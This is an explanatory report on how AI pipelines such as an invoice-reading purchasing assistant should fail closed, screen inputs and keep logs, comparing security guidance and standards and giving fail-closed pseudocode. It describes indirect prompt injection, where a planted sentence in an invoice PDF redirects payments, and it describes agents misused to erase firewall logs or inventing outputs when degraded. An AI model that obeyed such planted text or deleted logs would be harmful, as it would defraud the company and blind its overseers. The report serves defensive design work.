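# Fail-closed design, input screening and logging for AI systems: what security guidance asks and how well guardrails work

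## AI pipelines, guardrails and what it means to fail

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a likely next fragment from the text so far, adds that fragment and repeats. A model on its own produces only text, so organisations connect it to other software that fetches emails, opens files, searches databases and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. An AI pipeline is the whole chain of software that gathers content, passes it to a model and acts on the output. If the model's output also determines which steps come next, the pipeline is usually called an "agent".

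Connecting a model to mailboxes and payment systems creates a security problem, because strangers write some of the text that reaches it. Security agencies and standards bodies therefore ask that the system stop safely when something breaks, screen its inputs and record what it does. A guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, blocks, alters or escalates an input, an output or an action while the system runs.

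### An assistant that reads supplier email

Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing department uses an AI assistant that reads supplier emails, opens attachments, looks up orders and supplier records, and can send replies or propose payments. A packaging supplier emails to say that an invoice is overdue and attaches it as a PDF. A parser, which is software that turns a file into plain text, extracts the words. The pipeline puts them into the model's context (the text the model works from), along with the email and the company's standing instructions. The model outputs a request for the order record, and another program fetches the record, which also goes into the context. The model then drafts a reply and a payment proposal. Ordinary software sends the reply and files the proposal for an employee to approve.

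Companies already sell products like this. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors an inbox for PDF invoices, matches them to vendors and drafts purchase documents for a person to review. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* describes another agent, which sorts supplier emails into order confirmations and change requests. Farmlands Cooperative, a farmer-owned rural supplier in New Zealand, uses this second agent to summarise the changes suppliers request, and staff approve them. Microsoft, the vendor, reports in *Reinventing source-to-pay with agentic ERP* that the agent automates half of Farmlands' purchase-order email.

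Content enters the wholesaler's pipeline at six points.

| Entry point | In the example | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| User message | A buyer asks which invoices are overdue | Staff |
| Email | The supplier's note | Anyone who has the address |
| File | The attached invoice | Anyone who has the address |
| Retrieved document | A contract or price list that a search turns up | Staff, and suppliers whose documents the company keeps |
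| Tool result | The order record | Anyone who can fill in a field of that record |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier tasks | Anyone whose text found its way into the notes |

Only the user message reliably comes from inside the company. The last two rows are easy to overlook because the text looks like the company's own data when it reaches the model. For example, a delivery remark that a supplier typed into an order form months ago may come back as a tool result.

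The system can have effects through more than the reply and the payment proposal. Any lookup in an outside service sends text out of the company, a note written to memory will shape later tasks, and the summary on the buyer's screen may lead the buyer to act. Configuration also determines whether a person reviews an output before it takes effect. In Microsoft's Supplier Communications Agent, for instance, follow-up emails can be sent immediately or held as drafts for human review. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which agencies in four other countries co-wrote, recommends controls wherever information enters or exits.

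### Two kinds of attack in one invoice

Malware is software written to do harm. In a document, it typically abuses a flaw or feature of the program that opens the file, so that the program runs the attacker's code. In the wholesaler's pipeline, the target would be the parser or the PDF viewer on a buyer's computer, and the attack need not involve the language model.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an invoice can be a well-formed PDF that contains, among the line items, a sentence telling the model to use a different bank account. The parser correctly extracts the sentence, and the attack begins when the model processes it.

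*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the input separate so that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data are both text from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the vulnerabilities in applications built on language models to the same missing separation.

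NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who carries out the attack. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instructions in something the model will read later, and the main user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications they built. They already listed email as a delivery route. A buyer has little reason to attack their own assistant, so nearly all the danger to the wholesaler comes from indirect injection.

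*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as one of authority, in which text influences the system although its source has no right to direct it. In the invoice example, the supplier is entitled to state an amount and a due date, and the assistant would be useless if it ignored them, but the supplier has no authority to say which approval steps apply. Both statements arrive in the same file and the same language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) adds that the stakes rise once a model can act, because planted text can then trigger unintended actions or expose sensitive information instead of only distorting an answer.

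A file can carry malware, an injected instruction or both, and a check for one is poor protection against the other. A malware scanner has no malware to detect in a PDF whose only threat is an injected instruction. A check on the extracted text comes too late if the file compromised the parser during extraction. One attack can also enable the other. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes phishing emails whose injected text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

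### Detectors, thresholds and least privilege

Many guardrails rely on a detector, the component that labels content as malicious or harmless, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the wholesaler sets the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags an invoice scoring 0.93 but not one scoring 0.41. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate, the share of malicious items that the detector flags. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and purchasing staff have to deal with those items.

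The detector only labels its input, and the guardrail around it determines what happens next. Some guardrails contain no detector, such as a rule that payments may go only to bank accounts already in the supplier's record. David C recommends relying more on fixed safeguards like this, which constrain what the system can do, than on trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

Least privilege, a related principle, means giving a component only the access its task needs. The textbook chapter *Design Principles* illustrates it with a mail server, which must be able to write an incoming message into a holding directory. The server should give up access to that file as soon as it has written it, and it should never be able to open users' own files. For language models, David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes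 text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger with an email address would not be allowed to query the wholesaler's contracts, so under this rule the assistant should not be able to query them while it processes the stranger's email.

An assistant that strictly obeyed that rule would be less convenient. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong when convenience comes first. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

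### Failing open and failing closed

When a guardrail check errors, times out or gives an inconclusive result, a fail-open design lets the content or action go ahead unchecked, while a fail-closed design does not let it through. For example, if an office receptionist's computer crashes and visitors can't be checked against a list, letting everyone in until it restarts is failing open, and letting nobody in is failing closed. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, uses "failing open" more broadly, for any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options.

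"Fail-safe" is a much more ambiguous term. Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* explains that, in the lock trade, a fail-safe lock unlocks when the power goes off and a fail-secure lock stays locked. Both terms describe whether the door can be opened from the outside, and most products let people out in either case. Building codes require some locks, including electromagnetic ones, to release in a power cut. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) stresses that the purpose is to let people leave, not to let others enter.

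Official computing glossaries keep the locksmiths' distinction between "fail-safe" and "fail-secure". In NIST's entries, a system that fails safe protects data, property and life but may suffer a security compromise, while one that fails secure stays secure but something may be damaged. Yet the best-known use of "fail-safe" in computer security means refusing access, which a locksmith would call fail-secure. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance uses "fail-safe" in another sense, for agents that stop and escalate to a human reviewer when in doubt. "Fail open" and "fail closed" avoid this confusion because they describe only whether something is let through or blocked.

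The use of "fail-safe" to mean refusing access comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Fail-safe defaults, one of the paper's eight design principles, means that a system refuses access unless it has been explicitly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter.

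Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to show up quickly, whereas a mistake in one that excludes can stay hidden in normal use. Suppose the wholesaler pays only accounts on an approved list, and a clerk forgets to add a supplier. The supplier goes unpaid and telephones, and the clerk corrects the list that afternoon. If the wholesaler instead pays any account that isn't on a list of known frauds, and a fraudulent account is missing from that list, the wholesaler pays it and nobody telephones to report the mistake.

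Most detectors look for signs of malice and pass anything that shows none, so they raise no alert when they miss something malicious. A pipeline can require a positive "harmless" verdict before it releases anything, which prevents a crashed detector from letting content through. This requirement does not correct the detector's wrong verdicts.

*Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* raises a serious objection to treating refusal as safe. Massacci points out that Saltzer and Schroeder had the use of information in mind, and that denying someone control over a physical object can be dangerous. Massacci's example is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. An attack cut its internet connection, and the heaters rebooted repeatedly to restore contact until the heating shut down. An assistant that handles invoices is closer to the information case, but holding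 an email can still do harm if it contains, for example, a supplier's warning about a contaminated batch. Somebody therefore needs to review what the pipeline holds.

### A refusal, a missing answer and a wrong pass

People say that a guardrail "failed" to describe quite different events. We can illustrate these with the invoice containing the planted sentence about a new bank account, screened by a detector with a threshold of 0.8.

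When the invoice scores 0.93 and the guardrail holds it, nothing has broken, so the choice between failing open and failing closed doesn't arise. The refusal may still be a mistake, because a harmless supplier who writes "please disregard our previous instructions about delivery" could get the same score. The remedy for such mistakes is a better detector, a different threshold or a quick human review.

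Sometimes the check cannot return a result because the detector's server is down, the attachment is so long that the check times out, or the file has a password and yields no text to score. Fail-open and fail-closed designs differ only in how they handle these cases. A fail-open pipeline passes the invoice to the model unexamined, so an attacker who can provoke a timeout no longer has to fool the detector. A fail-closed pipeline holds the invoice, but a detector outage then also shuts down the purchasing inbox, which an attacker might also want. Ordinary business software already uses a version of the fail-closed approach. Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* states that the agent leaves an email of unclear intent for manual review. The doubt there is about what the supplier wants rather than about safety, but the email still goes to a person.

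Sometimes the check runs normally but approves an input it should have blocked. The malicious invoice scores 0.41 and passes without causing an error or timeout, so the fail-closed setting is not triggered and the rest of the pipeline treats the invoice like a legitimate one. Such misses may not be random. NIST warns that detection systems are themselves open to attack and may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor, so wording that gets past the detector may well also work on the assistant.

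Failing closed therefore helps only when the check returns no answer. When the check wrongly passes the email, the wholesaler depends on later limits on what the assistant can do. If payments can go only to accounts already on file, the planted sentence can at most lead the assistant to propose paying the real supplier. That rule doesn't restrict the assistant's reply, which could still reveal the company's negotiated prices to whoever sent the email.

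## What the official guidance and standards ask for

Security agencies, standards bodies and legislators have published more than a dozen documents that an organisation can consult on how its AI pipeline should behave when a check breaks. Most are voluntary, several are drafts, and few address the question directly. They show what their writers want organisations to do, but a recommendation to install a prompt injection filter does not show that such filters catch much. The two agency documents that cover deployment most fully give no test results for the controls they recommend.

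### Stopping, degrading and filtering in the May 2026 guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the broadest of these documents. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026 with two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises government, critical infrastructure and industry, and groups its recommendations by whether the reader develops, sells or operates agents.

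The agencies ask developers to build in fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms that limit how far a malfunction can spread. They ask vendors and operators to configure agents to stop and escalate to a human reviewer "in uncertain scenarios". The same list includes error handling, failover (switching to a backup) and graceful degradation, meaning an agent keeps some functions when others fail.

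The guidance does not use the phrase "fail closed". Its nearest recommendation is that an agent stop when it is uncertain, but a check can fail without making the agent uncertain. If the wholesaler's detector times out on an invoice, the assistant may show no uncertainty, because it has the invoice text and the order record, and nothing in its context shows that a check was missed. A model that has accepted a planted instruction may show none either. In a passage on accuracy, the agencies explain that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge. An agent's uncertainty is therefore a poor trigger for a safety stop. A better basis is the guidance's separate recommendation that designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

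The agencies recommend validating and sanitising all agent inputs, using prompt injection filters and semantic analysis to detect malicious instructions, and checking that the system has understood the intent before it acts. They say strong controls like these can "partially mitigate" many common risks, but don't estimate by how much. They also recommend that agents consider how far they can trust each data source, and that prompts follow a clear hierarchy of instructions. Both measures may help, but they depend on the model following a ranking it receives as text, and the UK post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection expresses doubt that a model can do so reliably.

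The recommended guardrails are layered: deny lists, safety policies enforced at the APIs, rule-based filters, anomaly detection, machine-learning detectors and constraints that the agent cannot override. One suggested layer is a second agent that checks each new task against policy before execution. Like any detector, it may miss the same problems as the model it checks.

Several recommendations concern outdated permissions. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component. The attacker then reaches account functions that should have required a new check for every request. Relying on an old approval without a new check is similar to failing open. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation for each request at a central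 policy decision point. That service can also fail, and the guidance leaves operators to decide whether an outage counts as an uncertain scenario.

The guidance does not recommend malware scanning for the emails, attachments and other files that an agent ingests, and it mentions malware only in the phishing example. An appendix of cyber security prerequisites lists sandboxing, rate limits and sanitisation, but not file scanning. This is most likely because the agencies want organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks, and many companies already scan email attachments. Anyone using the guidance as a complete checklist would still miss this control, as would a company that scans its email but also lets suppliers upload invoices through a web portal.

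The agencies devote much more space to logging. They want records of prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and deleting log records should require a person's approval. In another hypothetical scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

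For evaluation, the agencies recommend red teaming (exercises in which testers play the attacker), penetration tests, regular assessments of whether agents can get around their safeguards, and "chaos testing" (deliberately breaking components to see how the rest of the system responds). Of these, chaos testing is the most likely to show whether a pipeline fails closed. The agencies acknowledge that many evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which in their view makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

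They also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this rules out the wholesaler's assistant in its present form, because it reads contracts and proposes payments.

### Other joint documents from the agencies

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency wrote with six other agencies in April 2024, is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by somebody else. It expressly excludes organisations that use AI systems deployed by others, such as a wholesaler that subscribes to a hosted assistant.

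The sheet recommends validating and sanitising all input data to reduce malicious input, and gives prompt injection as its example. Sanitising means removing or neutralising the dangerous parts of an input. It works well when those parts have a recognisable form, such as a stray quotation mark in a database command, but a prompt injection can be a polite sentence about a new bank account. Two years later, six of the seven agencies that wrote the sheet, all but the FBI, recommended specialised filters and promised only partial mitigation.

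The 2024 sheet suggests AI-specific scanners, "if and when available", to look for malicious code in a model that an organisation has downloaded and wants to run. It has no item on the separate problem of an infected invoice.

NSA and its partners recommend rolling back automatically to the last known good version when something goes wrong, keeping a human in the loop as a failsafe, and having a way to cut all inbound connections in a major incident. These measures all depend on a person or system noticing the problem. The sheet gives no instruction for a less noticeable failure, in which input validation returns no result. It does recommend logging errors as well as inputs, outputs and intermediate states, which would at least leave a trace of the missing result. It also recommends outside audits and penetration tests before launch, and a full evaluation whenever the organisation changes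 the model version.

*AI Data Security*, a joint information sheet from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, followed in May 2025. It covers the data that organisations use to train and operate AI, and recommends tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures and checksums to detect tampering. These measures establish who supplied a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its contents are harmless. An attacker who controls a supplier's computer can send a correctly signed invoice with a planted sentence in it.

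NIST published the newest agency document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, in October 2026 with the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its full title uses the term "super intelligence", which a presidential order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

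Some of the practices are more concrete than the May guidance. Network access should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. Organisations should write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, build the means to enforce it automatically, and be able to block or terminate an agent quickly. One of the ten practices is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. But the document centres on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. A footnote says that actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction, so injection is not considered the primary cause of a control incident. The poisoned invoice is therefore largely outside the problem that NIST and its partners set out to solve.

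### NIST's control catalogue and its unfinished AI overlays

The clearest provisions for malware scanning and secure failure are in NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Its fifth revision dates from 2020, before today's AI assistants. US federal agencies must select controls from it, and other organisations may use it voluntarily.

In SI-3, its control on malicious code, NIST asks organisations to put protection at the points where information enters and leaves a system, and to scan files from external sources in real time as they are downloaded, opened or executed. Organisations then block or quarantine what the scanner finds, or take another action they have defined, and send an alert. They must also deal with false positives and their effect on availability. NIST includes SI-3 in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact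 systems. The control fits a parser that opens every attachment in the purchasing inbox well.

NIST's boundary protection control has an enhancement, SC-7(18), that asks organisations to prevent a system from entering an insecure state when a boundary device, such as a firewall or gateway, stops working. NIST calls this "fail secure", the nearest official equivalent to "fail closed". A related control, SC-24, asks that components fail to a known state. NIST includes both only in its baseline for high-impact systems, so a federal agency with a moderate-impact assistant would have to choose to add them.

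The catalogue also has a control for input validation, SI-10. It covers checks on properties such as length, character set and acceptable values, and the screening of inputs before they reach an interpreter that could wrongly execute them as commands. This suits a database better than a language model, which can be attacked with a well-formed sentence of ordinary length.

Whether a detector in front of a model counts as a boundary device is a matter of interpretation, which a NIST project could settle. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to one kind of system. The proposed overlays cover assistants built on language models, single agents, groups of agents, predictive AI and AI developers. NIST had aimed to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year,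 which began in October 2025. When the project page was last updated, on 20 October 2026, the most advanced text it listed was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, a category that includes systems that score or classify but not email assistants. Organisations will in any case be free to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

Two more NIST documents are drafts. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft from December, applies the institute's general framework for managing cyber risk to AI. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), released on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, updates the institute's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations with a focus on agents. A taxonomy gives organisations a shared vocabulary for threats, but it doesn't set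 requirements that an auditor could check the wholesaler against.

### OWASP's lists and two standards with the same initials

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, fills some of the gap with voluntary documents written by practitioners. In August, OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications for developers, architects and security teams. According to SC Media, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. The list also includes improper handling of the model's output.

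The ranking draws on expert judgement and recorded incidents, which do not fully agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Attacks may be rare, or they may have gone unrecognised. In a statement that OWASP published, Michael Bargury, a founder of the agent security company Zenity, said that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. His company sells protection against that risk, but his view is consistent with the agencies' emphasis on least privilege.

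The software company Respan reports that the new entry on injection also makes the UK post's point that a model has no clean equivalent to a parameterised query. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the OWASP announcement that security should be based on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. This is a different starting point from the NSA's 2024 advice to sanitise the input.

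OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems that act autonomously, came out in December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and cascading failures. Both lists rank risks, so an organisation cannot comply with them as it can with a specification. A third OWASP project, the AI Security Verification Standard, is closer to a specification because its requirements are written for a tester to verify and are graded by level.

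OWASP has also taken over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which defines the hooks, or points in an agent's operation, where an agent platform lets outside software enforce a safety policy. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate document with the same initials and a similar purpose. It describes itself as "fail-closed", a phrase the agencies avoid, and Microsoft says it handles failures in the policy, the evidence or the processing of a verdict. At each checkpoint, the software that runs the agent submits a snapshot of the situation and gets back a verdict, such as allow, warn, deny or escalate, which it must then enforce. The specification shows that engineers can state the requirement precisely, though it is a company's product in public preview and its details may still change.

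### A European standard and a European law

ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223, which grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. The standard separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities, and it requires developers to have their systems tested before release. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator demands it.

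The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but the relevant articles apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and managing critical infrastructure. An assistant that handles packaging invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It does not specify whether a system should block or proceed when a check fails. Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system in a safe state. Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. That wording can cover prompt injection, though it does not name it. Article 12 requires that systems record events automatically, and other articles require providers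 and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act also requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which is stricter than anything in the agencies' guidance.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A company with a high-risk system therefore needs to check the date in the text now in force.

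### The main texts compared

The table sets the two broad agency documents beside NIST's catalogue and the EU law.

| Document | Audience and force | When a check fails | Malware in incoming files | Injected instructions | Logs | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators of agents; voluntary | Stop and escalate when uncertain; degrade gracefully | No item | Injection filters and semantic analysis | Prompts, tool calls, reasoning, decisions, actions | Red teaming, penetration tests, chaos tests |
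| NSA, April 2024 | Organisations running AI that others built; voluntary | Rollback, human failsafe, emergency disconnection | No item; scanners for models only | Sanitise all input | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states, errors | Outside audit; full evaluation after a model change |
| SP 800-53, revision 5, 2020 | US federal agencies, binding; others, voluntary | Boundary devices fail secure, in high-impact systems | Scan files from external sources | General input validation | Type, time, place, source and outcome of each event, and who was involved | Regular assessment of controls |
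| EU AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI; binding | Fail-safe plans as one option; a means to halt safely | Not named in Article 15 | Measures against inputs designed to cause errors | Automatic event records, kept at least six months | Tests against thresholds set in advance |

An organisation that follows only the AI-specific guidance would have an injection filter and extensive logs, but might have no malware scan and no rule for what happens when a detector is down. The older catalogue covers both, but someone has to think of applying its general IT controls to the software that feeds the model.

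### Agreement, conflict and requests that nobody can test

The documents overlap most in recommending least privilege and logging. The agencies ask for both in 2024 and again in 2026, and NIST's catalogue has long included them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same organisations wrote much of the material. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, helped write all four joint documents described above. Their repeated advice reflects a settled view among a small group of agencies, which may well be right, rather than four independent findings.

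The sharpest conflict is within the May 2026 guidance, which calls for agents both to stop when uncertain and to degrade gracefully. An agent that stops is safer but less available, while one that keeps working after some parts fail may have lost the part that made it safe. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw makes a group of agents hand tasks back and forth until resources run short. Some components fail, and agents start to invent outputs that others accept as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious tool. The guidance doesn't specify which functions may continue and which must stop, so the pipeline's designer has to decide.

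A second difficulty is that the agencies want doubtful cases escalated to people, but warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The October 2026 practices lean towards automated enforcement and rapid termination. The two approaches can coexist if the software blocks an action immediately and a person reviews it later, but the May guidance does not specify that order. Its logging requests are also in tension, because the agencies want both comprehensive records of everything an agent does and economical storage, and they acknowledge that much of the material is repetitive.

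Many of the requests are too vague to test. A tester can't establish whether the wholesaler's input validation is "robust", because the guidance gives no detection rate, false positive rate or set of attacks to try. The phrase "uncertain scenarios" is also too vague to test. Other items in the same document are easy to check. A tester can try to write to the logs from the agent's account, present a cryptographic key that is missing from the trusted registry, or have the agent try to raise its own privileges, and see whether the system refuses.

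The wholesaler can make a vague request testable by stating the condition and the response, for example "if the detector returns no verdict within ten seconds, the pipeline holds the email and its attachments and alerts the purchasing manager". A tester can check this by switching the detector off and sending an invoice. Many controls in NIST's catalogue encourage similar precision by leaving blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan and what to do with the findings. An auditor can then check the system against those answers, although the organisation is free to choose undemanding ones.

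## Designing a pipeline that fails closed

The ten-second rule deals with a slow detector, but a check can also fail to answer because it has crashed, used up its quota or received a file it can't open. Programmers often decide what happens next without realizing it. The engineering blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, from tianpan.co, traces the choice to exception handling, the code that runs when something goes wrong. A guardrail fails open if that code logs the error and carries on, and fails closed if it turns every error into a refusal. According to the post, almost no team can say which it has. The problem is also common in ordinary web software. OWASP's 2025 list of web vulnerabilities introduced a category for mishandled errors, and Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* counts 24 types of weakness in it, including failing open.

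### Nine ways a check can fail to answer

| Failure | How it turns into failing open | What failing closed requires |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The pipeline stops waiting and continues | Hold the item at the deadline, and ignore an "allow" that arrives late |
| Crash | The calling code logs the error and moves on | Hold everything the check guards until it is back |
| Overload | The pipeline skips some checks to clear the backlog | Queue or turn away new work, and cap each sender's share of capacity |
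| Exhausted quota | The code reads "limit reached" as "nothing found" | Treat it as an outage, and alert staff well before the limit |
| Unreadable output from a model used as judge | A loose parser finds the word "allow" somewhere in the reply | Accept only the exact expected form, and otherwise hold |
| Unsupported file type | The check inspects nothing and reports no problem | Report "not examined", and quarantine the file |
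| Content over the size limit | The check reads the first part and clears the whole | Hold the whole item, or release only the part that the check read |
| Missing policy file | An empty list of rules forbids nothing | Refuse to start, or hold all actions, until a valid policy loads |
| Expired cached approval | The pipeline reuses an old "allow" during an outage | Test the expiry time at the moment of execution, and ask again |

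A catch-all error handler covers crashes and timeouts, but not unsupported files, oversized files or empty policies, because in those cases the check may finish normally and report that it found nothing wrong. A check therefore needs at least three possible results: allowed, denied and not examined. If the wholesaler's detector can report only "malicious" or "clean", it will probably label a password-protected invoice with no readable text as clean.

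Unreadable output is a newer problem, which arises because many checks are now language models. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) built a check that searches what programmers type to AI coding assistants for passwords, personal data and confidential information before the text reaches the coding model. It is designed to fail closed, so it blocks the text if there is a timeout, a network error, an unrecognised decision or a reply that isn't valid JSON (a standard format for structured data). Park and colleagues reason that nobody can undo a leak, whereas a wrong block only inconveniences a programmer.

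In Park and colleagues' final test of 927 prompts, the judge returned valid JSON only 89.9% of the time, and a fallback routine extracted a decision from the other 93 replies. If formatting errors were spread evenly, blocking all 93 would have stopped about 56 of the 559 harmless prompts for bad formatting alone, compared with the 17 that the system wrongly blocked. But a routine that searches malformed text for a decision can extract an "allow" that the judge never gave. It may be better to choose a judge that keeps to the format. Two other models they tested, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, returned valid JSON every time, although both caught fewer of the sensitive prompts.

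An approval can be invalid even if it hasn't expired. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests rule-based guardrails on agents that use tools, also rejects an approval that the agent has already used or that the customer gave for a different action. Authorisation failures were the most common type of violation in its tests, accounting for 572 tool calls, of which 338 changed something without the customer's confirmation.

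### Pseudocode with one route to "allow"

Only one line in the decision function below returns "allow". Every other path, including every error, ends in a hold or a refusal.

```
function decide(action):
    try:
        policy = load_policy()               # error if missing or invalid
        if policy.forbids(action):
            return REFUSE
        reply = ask_check(action, policy, timeout = 10 seconds)
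        verdict = parse_strictly(reply)      # error unless complete and valid
        if verdict.decision == "deny":
            return REFUSE
        if verdict.decision == "allow"
           and verdict.covers == fingerprint(action, policy)
           and verdict.expires_at > now()
           and use_once(verdict.id)          # true only the first time
           and write_to_log(action, verdict):  # true only once stored
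            return ALLOW
        return HOLD
    on any error:
        return HOLD

function perform(proposed):
    action = frozen_copy(proposed)           # nobody can edit it after the check
    result = decide(action)
    if result == ALLOW:
        execute(action)
    else:
        put_aside(action, result)
```

"Refuse" means that a rule or the check rejected the item, and "hold" means that there was no usable answer. Keeping the two separate helps because a held item may be fine and somebody should look at it.

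The fingerprint is a short code computed from the action's details and the policy version, so it changes if any of them changes. Without it, the assistant could get approval to pay £400 and then use that approval to pay £4,000. Freezing the action prevents anything from altering the request between approval and execution. If a language model is the judge, it should output only "allow" or "deny". Ordinary code then adds the fingerprint, expiry time and identification number, because a model that reads an attacker's text shouldn't also write the details that make an approval valid.

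*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies the same structure to robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. The gate then runs six tests, including checks on the signature, the expiry time and whether the action is on the list. Any of the six can end in rejection. If an action needs a supervisor's approval and lacks it, the gate requests that approval. Only the last line of the procedure returns "accept". In 240 attack trials, two small models proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109.

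In the same experiments, an early version of the gate accepted an unwanted return to base because the signed mission left out the condition that the battery had to be low. The code was working correctly, but a gate of this kind enforces the policy as written, so failing closed can't make up for a missing rule.

Two assumptions in the pseudocode need support from the rest of the system. The "use once" test relies on a stored record of used approvals, and Chepuri and Srivastava point out that restoring this record from an earlier snapshot can make a used approval valid again. The error handler works only while the gate process is running. If the whole process crashes, the outcome depends on whether the agent has another way to act. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against a controller that executes the model's raw plan when the gate crashes. The wholesaler can avoid this by giving the payment system's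 credentials only to the gate, so that the assistant cannot pay anyone while the gate is down.

### Where the gate has to sit

The gate can't be an instruction to the model, because text that reaches the model may override it. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports guidance from specialists at the cloud provider AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that "the model is never the control." They recommend instead applying the user's own permissions when the system retrieves a record, so that text the user isn't allowed to see never enters the model's context.

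A pipeline needs enforcement on both sides of the model. Ordinary software decides which emails, files and records may enter the context (the data interface) and which of the model's proposed actions to execute (the tool interface). Checks at the tool interface have an advantage because they examine structured requests, such as an account number and an amount, while checks on incoming email have to interpret prose.

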